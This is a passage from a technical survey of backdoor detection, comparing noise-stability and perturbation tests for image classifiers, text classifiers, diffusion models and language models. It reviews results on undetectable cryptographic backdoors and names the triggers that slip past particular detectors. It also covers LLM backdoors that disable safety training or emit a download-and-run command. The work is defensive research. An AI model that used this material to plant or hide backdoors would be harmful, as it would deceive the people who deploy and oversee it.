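The diffusion model may remove part of a trigger, so a low figure in the last column does not prove that noise alone would have stopped the attack. When Yang and colleagues kept the noise from both stages but skipped the restoration, attack success was below 6% for nine of the ten attacks and 16% for the stripes. Accuracy on clean images dropped to between 48% and 59%.

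Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *BDFirewall* that a trigger's visibility does not always predict its robustness. A small patch counts as nearly invisible because it barely changes the image's overall structure, yet only strong noise on the patch destroys it. They distinguish triggers that replace the pixels they cover, triggers that mix faintly with the whole image, and triggers that change the image almost imperceptibly. They consider only the last group fragile.

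Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, later tested SampDetox on a CIFAR-10 network with a 6-by-6 patch trigger, and the attack still succeeded 98.8% of the time. In SampDetox's own tests, a patch attack succeeded 2.1% of the time after both stages. Miah and Bi suspect that the diffusion model reconstructs a patch of that size. For the warp trigger, they measured a success rate of 5.4%, close to the 5.6% in SampDetox's own tests.

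Several studies find that warping triggers are fragile under noise, while the tolerance of patch triggers depends on the patch. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a full-contrast 6-by-6 colour patch can move an image by an L2 distance of 10.4, twice as far as a 3-by-3 patch can. But a trigger that moves the image further does not always tolerate more noise. A warp shifts edges all over the picture and may move the image a long way, yet the network can still be sensitive to small deviations from the warp.

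### Triggers that depend on the rest of the picture

A trigger can survive every noisy copy and still leave $W_\sigma$ unchanged. Let $Y$ be the class that the network would give a noisy copy without the trigger. If the trigger is intact and the network otherwise reads the picture as before, the triggered copy gets the class $g(Y)$, where $g$ is the attacker's rule. Entropy cannot grow when one relabels outcomes:

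$$H(g(Y))\le H(Y),$$

and it stays the same if $g$ keeps different classes apart. An all-to-one backdoor merges all the classes into one, so the entropy drops to zero. Other rules merge few classes or none. The table uses a photograph whose 250 noisy copies split into 150 dogs, 60 cats and 40 deer.

| Backdoor | Votes with the trigger | $W_\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 150 dog, 60 cat, 40 deer | 0.94 |
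| Every class becomes "ship" | 250 ship | 0 |
| Each class becomes the next | 150 frog, 60 deer, 40 dog | 0.94 |
| Only dogs become "ship" | 150 ship, 60 cat, 40 deer | 0.94 |

The trigger therefore makes everything else in the input irrelevant only in the all-to-one case. If the target in the last row were "cat", two groups of votes would merge and $W_\sigma$ would fall to 0.44, so a source-specific backdoor can leave a weak signal. Real networks also learn the attacker's rule imperfectly. In the source-specific attack by Tang and colleagues, the trigger worked on some images from other classes, so it had some influence of its own.

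Grosse and colleagues found low $W_\sigma$ for successful triggers in all-to-all attacks, but $W_\sigma$ may have been just as low for the same pictures without the trigger, so their finding does not refute this argument.

Detectors based on other disturbances do badly on such backdoors. Fu and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an all-to-all backdoor that moves each digit up by one, with an attack success rate of 95%. STRIP had an AUC of 0.46 on it. STRIP lays another digit over the input, so the network has two digits it could move up, and its prediction is as uncertain as for a clean image. Fu and colleagues' own detector reached an AUC of 0.94, and at their chosen threshold it caught every triggered digit and flagged 7.6% of clean ones. Triggered and clean digits differed most clearly when Fu and colleagues pasted a large central part of the input into other images. STRIP and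 SCALE-UP were also weak against source-specific triggers in the CIFAR-10 benchmarks, whereas TED++, which does not disturb the input, detected them reliably.

Sample-specific triggers fail for another reason, which seems to be that they are fragile. Their pattern differs from picture to picture, but the target class usually does not, so the attacker's rule does not keep $W_\sigma$ high. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, two triggers of this kind rarely survived light noise and restoration. The warp, which *CBD* also counts as sample-specific, is fragile too. SCALE-UP did well against sample-specific triggers, so brightening an image evidently leaves intact some triggers that noise may destroy.

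All these rates also depend on the attacker not anticipating the test, because an attacker who does can make the stability scores of triggered and clean inputs overlap.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

The failures so far concern particular triggers and detectors. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved a more general result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. If certain problems in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The detector sees the model but no triggered input.

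They give two kinds of construction:

- The first works for any classifier and hides the backdoor from anyone who can only submit inputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert.
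- The second hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features, and the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard, which follows if certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. A similar construction for another simple network assumes that sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard.

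Titration, CBD and every other quick noise test for whole models are efficient algorithms, so the theorems apply to them whatever the choice of σ.

The theorems do not cover a defender who holds a triggered input, but $W_\sigma$ also fails in that case for the cosine network. The trigger is a fixed vector that the attacker adds to an input. Adding it to practically any input, including a noisy copy, reverses the model's decision between two classes. If 80% of the noisy copies of a clean input get class A, about 80% of the noisy copies of the triggered input get class B, so the entropy is the same at every σ. This is the relabelling argument again, with a rule that swaps two classes.

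Goldwasser and colleagues point out a weakness in such a trigger. It is the same vector every time, so someone who learns it from one triggered input can apply it to any other. They call the construction a proof of concept because practitioners usually go on to train all of a network's layers. They also think backdoors from data poisoning are unlikely to be undetectable in the strict sense, because known statistical methods can find traces of them.

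None of the hardness assumptions has a proof, and a proof that one-way functions exist would also show that P ≠ NP. Researchers were still building on these assumptions in the second half of 2026. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026) describes the hardness of CLWE as a conjecture. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) assumes that sparse PCA is hard and extends the guarantee to standard architectures. A fast algorithm for one of these problems would remove the guarantee that rests on it. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents a construction that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

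### Noise as a remedy

Goldwasser and colleagues also study what noise can do against a backdoor that nobody has detected. Instead of the model's output $h(x)$, which lies between −1 and 1, the user takes the average output $\tilde h(x)$ over noisy copies. For any model, however malicious, they prove that

$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-y\rVert_2 .$$

If $y$ is the triggered version of $x$ and the trigger's norm is small compared with the noise level $σ$, the model's average outputs over noisy copies of $x$ and $y$ are close, so the backdoor has little effect.

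This reduces accuracy. If the true answer changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and inputs are evenly spread over some region, the average error grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.1, this limit is $11L$, which is useful only when $L$ is well below 0.1. The user can check the accuracy by experiment, because the first inequality does not depend on any assumption about the true answers.

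For visible patches, the inequality guarantees that averaging works only when the noise is impractically strong. For a full-contrast 3-by-3 patch of length 5.2, bringing the two averages within 0.5 of each other requires σ = 40. Even with the best possible constant in place of $e\sqrt2$, σ would have to be about 8, which would hide the picture completely. Averaging is certain to work only when σ is well above the length of the trigger, but a low $W_\sigma$ requires σ to be well below it. In practice, averaging can defeat a warp at a much smaller σ, because noise much shorter than an exact trigger is enough to break it.

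### When a defender can win in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study input-level detection as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions, each of which answers 0 or 1.
2. Chance draws a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It has to differ from $f$ on $x^*$, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
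4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to decide which.

The trigger must be drawn at random. If the attacker could choose it, either function could be the original and the other the backdoored version, and no defender could tell which was which.

With unlimited computing power, the result depends on the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs to which its functions can give every possible combination of answers. The best probability of winning that the defender can guarantee is

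$$\max\!\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(\mathrm{VC}\cdot\varepsilon)\right),$$

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender therefore wins almost always if ε is much smaller than 1/VC. To do so, the defender collects the suspect function's answers on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, few enough that the sample has at least a four-in-five chance of missing every altered input. A learning algorithm then predicts the answer for the input in question from this sample. After many repetitions, the defender rejects the input if most predictions contradict the function's own answer.

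This strategy takes exponential time in general, but it is efficient for any class that an efficient algorithm can learn. For polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a very broad class, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even when given the triggered input. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two rewritten programs that behave identically. In July 2026, *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* still described obfuscation as far too inefficient for practical use, though researchers believe it exists under well-founded assumptions. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their construction.

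These results don't involve input noise, because the game doesn't define a distance between inputs. The attacker may change the function at a single isolated point, where a little noise would restore the original answer. A second strategy in the paper randomizes the function rather than the input. The defender draws a random function that agrees with the suspect one on most inputs and checks whether the two also agree on the suspicious input. This resembles the detectors that alter a network's weights or switch off some of its neurons, and its guarantee is almost as good as the voting strategy's.

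The game also differs from most of the attacks in the experiments because its trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. A photograph with a bright square in the corner falls outside that distribution, so a defender may recognise it as unusual without examining the model.

### What the replies establish

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that the cryptographic results do not apply to attackers who only poison data. If the model learns the trigger rule only from the labels of the poisoned examples, then a successful attack shows that ordinary training can learn the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover it. In experiments with four language models, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that was effective for the attacker.

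Kaneko's result does not cover the constructions of Goldwasser et al. and Christiano et al., because their attackers control the random numbers or the function itself. The result is also about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It requires the defender to have labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most defenders lack.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a user can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, by querying the model and combining its answers. The idea comes from random self-reducibility. In the standard example, where $f$ is linear, the user finds $f(x)$ by drawing a random $r$ and calculating $f(x+r)-f(r)$. Each query is, by itself, a random point, so the attacker's trigger has no special influence on either. If the model is wrong on a share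 ε of random inputs, the result is correct with probability at least $1-2\varepsilon$, even when $x$ is the trigger.

This differs from the noise in $W_\sigma$, which stays near the input and so may never leave the region where the trigger works. The remedy requires the true answers to have a suitable structure, whatever the attacker did to the model. The paper's defences of this kind cover functions that are almost linear or almost polynomial, but the true labels of photographs have no known structure of that sort.

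## Text, diffusion and language models

Measuring $W_\sigma$ requires an input that can change slightly and an output that is easy to count. Image classifiers have both. Text classifiers have countable outputs, but a word cannot be changed by 1%. Image generators and chatbots seldom produce exactly the same output twice, which makes their outputs hard to count. Researchers working on these models have therefore changed words, internal vectors or weights, and they often compare whole images or texts instead of votes.

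### Changing the words

A text classifier splits its input into words or parts of words and represents each one by a list of numbers, called its embedding. A defender with access to the embeddings could add Gaussian noise to them, but the noisy versions would not correspond to real words. The simplest alternative, which is also available to a defender who can only submit text, is to replace some of the words at random.

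Pixel noise slightly changes every pixel of a trigger patch, but word replacement leaves a one-word trigger intact in some copies and removes it entirely from others. Suppose each word has a 10% chance of being replaced, and the model returns to the original class whenever the trigger is gone. The target class then gets 90% of the votes, and the entropy is 0.33. If half the words are replaced, the entropy reaches 0.69, the maximum for two classes. A clean review that expresses the same opinion in many different words could easily have lower entropy.

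Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *RAP*, blame this effect for the weak results of STRIP, the blending detector, when it replaces words in text. Their own method adds a word and leaves the rest of the text alone. The defender picks a class $t$ to protect, such as "not spam", and a rare word $r$. They then adjust the embedding of $r$ until placing it in front of clean texts from class $t$ lowers the probability of that class by a moderate amount, for example at least 0.1. For each new text $x$ that the model assigns to $t$, the score is

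$$\delta(x)=q_t(x)-q_t(r+x),$$

where $r+x$ is the text with the extra word. A small drop suggests a trigger. As with STRIP, the defender sets the threshold using only clean examples. The test takes only two predictions per text, but the defender has to be able to edit the model's embeddings.

The method relies on the trigger working regardless of the surrounding text, which Yang and colleagues tested. They trained an Amazon review classifier with the trigger "cf" and put the trigger into strings of 200 random words. The model classified 99.56% of these strings as positive, the attacker's target label.

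The detectors were compared on classifiers built from BERT, a widely used language model, with thresholds set for 1% false positives. On three sets of reviews, RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts, while STRIP missed between 1% and 48%. On two sets of offensive messages, RAP missed at most 0.2% in five of six tests and 9.7% in the other, while STRIP missed between 11% and 88%. A third detector, ONION, deletes words that make a text improbable. It missed 3% to 8% of the rare-word triggers in reviews, but at least 99% of the triggers that were whole, natural sentences.

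RAP did much worse against less conspicuous triggers. *BDMMT* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested it on look-alike characters, sentences containing a particular combination of ordinary words, and new sentences that a language model writes for each text. RAP caught 99.9% of the character triggers in news articles but almost none in two sets of reviews. On the other two kinds of trigger, it did no better than guessing. The word RAP adds may have been so strong that it also lowered the target's probability on triggered texts, a risk the RAP paper mentions. Loss of the trigger can't explain the results, because RAP removes nothing from the text.

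The figures for word combinations call for some caution, though. In five of the six tests of STRIP and RAP, the detection rate equals the false positive rate to two decimal places, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

### Altering the classifier

Wei and colleagues' own method alters the model instead of the text. In a first experiment, they made 100 copies of a backdoored classifier of film reviews, reversed the sign of some neurons' outputs in each, and compared the copies' predicted probabilities with those of the unaltered model. The predictions changed much more for 100 clean reviews than for 100 triggered ones, and a threshold on the total change across the copies could separate the two groups. This is probably the closest result to backdoor smoothing in text, although the disturbance is in the model rather than the input.

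The full detector, BDMMT, is more elaborate:

1. The defender retrains the suspect model three times, each time planting a known backdoor with a different kind of trigger.
2. They make 100 altered copies of each retrained model.
3. For each text, they record how much the predicted probability changes in each copy.
4. They train a small network to recognise the pattern of changes that their own triggers produce, and flag a new text if any of the three retrained models shows such a pattern.

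This takes more than 300 model runs per text. It also assumes that the attacker's trigger behaves like one of the defender's.

Wei and colleagues tried adding Gaussian noise to the weights, among other alterations. The table compares this noise, applied to 7% of the weights, with the most accurate of the other alterations for each kind of trigger. In these tests the defender already knew what kind of trigger to expect.

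| Trigger | Caught, Gaussian noise | False positives | Caught, best alternative | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike characters | 99.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Combination of ordinary words | 36% | 1.8% | 96% | 3.7% |
| Generated sentence | 92% | 0.8% | 98% | 0.4% |
| Text rewritten in the style of the Bible | 83% | 29% | 92% | 5.4% |

Gaussian noise was nearly as good as the alternatives for two of the triggers and much worse for the other two. The best alternative also varied, so the result depends on which part of the model the defender disturbs. When the defender didn't know the kind of trigger, BDMMT detected between 89% and 100% of texts with character, word or sentence triggers, and flagged between 2% and 18% of clean ones. It detected between 48% and 94% of texts with triggers that imitate the style of the Bible, song lyrics or Shakespeare.

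BBCaL looks more like $W_\sigma$ in form. According to *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026), it needs only the model's predictions and measures how consistent they stay as the defender alters a text step by step.

### A similar signal from a model without a backdoor

Peng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models*, report that triggered texts are more robust to random changes than clean ones. They mask 10% of the words in a text $x$, let a language model fill the gaps, and repeat this $k$ times. The score is based on the perturbation discrepancy, the average fall in log probability:

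$$d(x)=\log p(x)-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde x_i).$$

The discrepancy is usually smaller for triggered texts. But $p$ comes from a general language model such as GPT-2, and the detector never queries the suspect classifier. The discrepancy would be the same without a backdoor, so its smaller size is not evidence of backdoor smoothing. Peng and colleagues explain that strongly styled text is already hard for a general language model to predict, so changing a few more words has less effect.

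Peng and colleagues' results are consistent with their method detecting unusual text. The AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98 for triggers that change the grammar of a sentence, but only 0.65 to 0.83 for rare words, even though a rare word can control the prediction almost completely. Much of the signal is present without any perturbation. For reviews rewritten as poetry, log probability alone had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the full method. Peng and colleagues report that the method also detects adversarial examples and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

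This kind of detector is useful for cleaning a training set before there is a model to test. However, if the trigger is a style such as verse, the detector may also flag honest users who write that way.

### Image generators and the similarity of their outputs

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and gradually removing it over many steps. Some need only the starting noise, while text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion also follow a written prompt. The trigger can therefore be a pattern in the starting noise or something in the prompt. The attacker's target may be one fixed picture, a kind of object or a style.

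*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea behind $W_\sigma$ to diffusion models. For a model without prompts, it adds Gaussian noise with a weight of 0.01 to the starting noise. For a text-to-image model, it appends an unrelated phrase such as "Iron Man" to the prompt. By default it does this four times. A separate network turns each resulting picture into a vector. The score is essentially the average similarity between these vectors, and a high score suggests a trigger.

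They support this with an argument about variance. Let $v_c$ and $v_b$ be the variances of the pictures from clean and triggered inputs, and suppose the perturbation multiplies the variance of the starting noise by $\rho^2$. One of their lemmas states that this divides the variance of the output by $\rho^2$. If $v_c\ge v_b+\rho^2$ to begin with, then afterwards

$$\frac{v_c}{\rho^2}-\frac{v_b}{\rho^2}\ge 1 .$$

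The argument thus assumes that clean inputs produce more varied pictures, which is most of what it is meant to show. Adding noise also makes $\rho$ greater than 1, which narrows the gap under this formula.

Some of the variation may come from the sampler rather than the small added noise. Samplers in many diffusion models draw fresh random numbers at every step, so the same input gives a different picture each time. Generating four pictures from the unchanged input would show how much the added noise contributes.

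In their own tests of UFID, Guan and colleagues found AUCs of 0.96 to 1.00 for models without prompts and 0.81 to 0.96 for text-to-image models. Wang, Gu and colleagues (*Backdoor Sentinel*, 2026) and Li, Li and colleagues (*Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, 2026) later retested UFID on Stable Diffusion and got much worse results for most attacks.

| Attack | AUC in *UFID* | AUC in *Backdoor Sentinel* | AUC in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* |
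|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion (one fixed picture) | 0.94–0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Rickrolling (look-alike letter) | 0.87–0.91 | – | 0.37 |
| Personalization (new concept from a few pictures) | 0.81–0.82 | 0.71 | – |
| BadT2I (object, style or part of the picture) | 0.86–0.94, with an extra check | 0.45–0.60 | 0.29 |
| EvilEdit (one object becomes another) | – | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| IBA (sentence structure) | – | – | 0.14 |

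Only the attack with a single fixed picture was easy to detect in all three studies. On IBA, the clean prompt produced more similar pictures than the triggered prompt in about 86% of pairs, while UFID relies on the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues point out that the attacker's content in BadT2I and EvilEdit often fills only part of the picture, so the rest stays as varied as usual.

Guan and colleagues had already found that UFID could hardly detect a BadT2I backdoor that turns motorbikes into bicycles. Pictures of bicycles vary as much as pictures of motorbikes. Similarly, an all-to-all backdoor relabels an image classifier's votes without reducing their entropy. The extra check in the table tests whether the picture matches the prompt.

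The score also depends on which encoder measures similarity. For the Rickrolling attack, tested on captions of Pokémon pictures, the AUC was 0.91 when the CLIP encoder compared the pictures and 0.66 with an encoder trained on ImageNet.

UFID adds words after the prompt so that the trigger stays intact. Edits to the prompt itself can break the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2024) describes an attack in which the prompt "beautiful car" produces a Chow Chow dog. Misspelling the first word as "beautful" produced a car again. Across the attacks in that study, small edits often reduced the success rate from 100% to zero.

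### Less consistency from step to step

Wang and colleagues measure consistency within the generation of a single picture. At each step $t$, a diffusion model predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ it should remove. They calculate the mean squared difference between the predictions at adjacent steps,

$$\mathrm{TNC}_t=\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1}),$$

and flag a prompt if this value is unusually large at any step they check. The limits come from 500 clean prompts. With clean prompts the predictions change smoothly, whereas triggers cause sudden jumps, early on for some attacks and halfway through or later for others. The defender doesn't need the weights but does need a record of the noise predictions.

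The average AUC over five attacks was 0.91, compared with 0.65 for UFID. On VillanDiffusion the two detectors had AUCs of 1.00 and 0.98, so triggered prompts led both to more similar pictures and to less consistent predictions from one step to the next. These findings are compatible because a model can change its prediction abruptly while generating a picture and still produce nearly the same picture every time.

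Li and colleagues disturb the model's cross-attention, the part that determines how strongly each word of the prompt influences each region of the picture. If $S$ contains the attention scores and $V$ the information from the words, they replace the usual response with

$$R^\lambda=\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)\,V$$

and measure its mean squared distance from $R^1$, the response without scaling. They show that, for λ close to 1, the average distance is approximately $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, with one coefficient Γ for clean prompts and another for triggered ones. If the coefficients differ, so do the responses. The theorem does not establish that they differ, nor which is larger. Li and colleagues state that the sign depends on the attack. In practice they also use factors from 0.2 to 20, well outside the range where the approximation is reliable.

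Because the direction of the effect varies, SET learns the normal range of responses from 1,000 clean prompts and flags anything outside it, rather than looking for unusually stable prompts. It averaged an AUC of 0.95 over five attacks, compared with 0.86 for the best competitor. On IBA, its AUC was 0.93 but its accuracy was only 65%, so it ranked most prompts correctly but put the boundary in the wrong place. The defender also needs access to the model's internals.

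### What counts as the same answer from a language model

There is little direct evidence about large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Two answers can mean the same thing without sharing a sentence, so counting exact matches would make almost every prompt look unstable. If the attacker's target is a fixed text, a defender can check whether each answer contains it. For other targets, the defender could sort the answers into categories such as "refuses" and "complies", or measure how similar their meanings are. Each method gives a different score for the same answers.

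Language models usually draw each token at random from their predicted probabilities, so answers vary even when the prompt does not. Let $x'$ be a perturbed prompt and $Y$ the category of the answer. The total entropy has two parts:

$$H(Y)=\mathbb E_{x'}\big[H(Y\mid x')\big]+I(Y;x').$$

The first term is the variation from random sampling, and the second, the mutual information, is the variation from changing the prompt. If a model refuses a request 70% of the time whatever the wording, $H(Y)$ is 0.61, all of it from sampling. To separate the two terms, a defender has to sample several answers to each version of the prompt. With fifty versions and ten answers each, checking one suspicious prompt would take 500 generations.

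Always choosing the most probable token removes the random variation from sampling. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *ConfGuard*, but don't perturb the prompt. They found that backdoored models produce a fixed target text with steadily high confidence, a pattern they call "sequence lock". ConfGuard raises an alarm when more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 0.99. Even with random sampling, a model would reproduce a run of eleven such tokens at least about 90% of the time.

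In tests on three open models with seven to eight billion parameters, ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered prompts in most settings and raised few false alarms. The main target output was a command that downloads and runs a program. Wang and colleagues attribute the model's high confidence in the target to repetition. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three rounds, the target appears 3,000 times and each clean example three times. A clean model might be just as confident when it reproduces a well-known licence text. The method is also poorly suited to a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests in varied wording.

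*Probe before You Talk* (2025) deals with backdoors that switch off a model's safety training. The defender joins each incoming prompt to a fixed harmful request, the probe, and compares the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer with those for the probe alone. In a test with 100 harmful prompts, adding the trigger generally produced a large shift, while prompts without it had little effect. A large change is the warning sign here because the suspicious prompt acts as the perturbation. The result fits the idea that a trigger dominates the text around it, but the test does not measure whether the triggered prompt itself gives stable answers.

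When whole language models are tested, instability can also be a sign of a backdoor. *CLIBE* (2024) found that backdoored text generators were much more susceptible than clean ones to small, specially constructed changes in their weights. After such a change, the toxicity of the generated sentences shifted consistently in backdoored models and erratically in clean ones. Like the noise tests for whole image classifiers, this test shows how easily a model moves towards the attacker's target, rather than how stable its output is once the trigger is present. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes another whole-model test, which feeds a model's output back to it as input.

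Nobody seems to have published a direct counterpart of the Grosse experiments for a large language model. An experimenter who knows the trigger could reword clean and triggered prompts while keeping the trigger intact, sample several answers to each version, and repeat the procedure on a model without the backdoor. A defender doesn't know which words to keep, so some rewordings would remove the trigger and make the answers vary.
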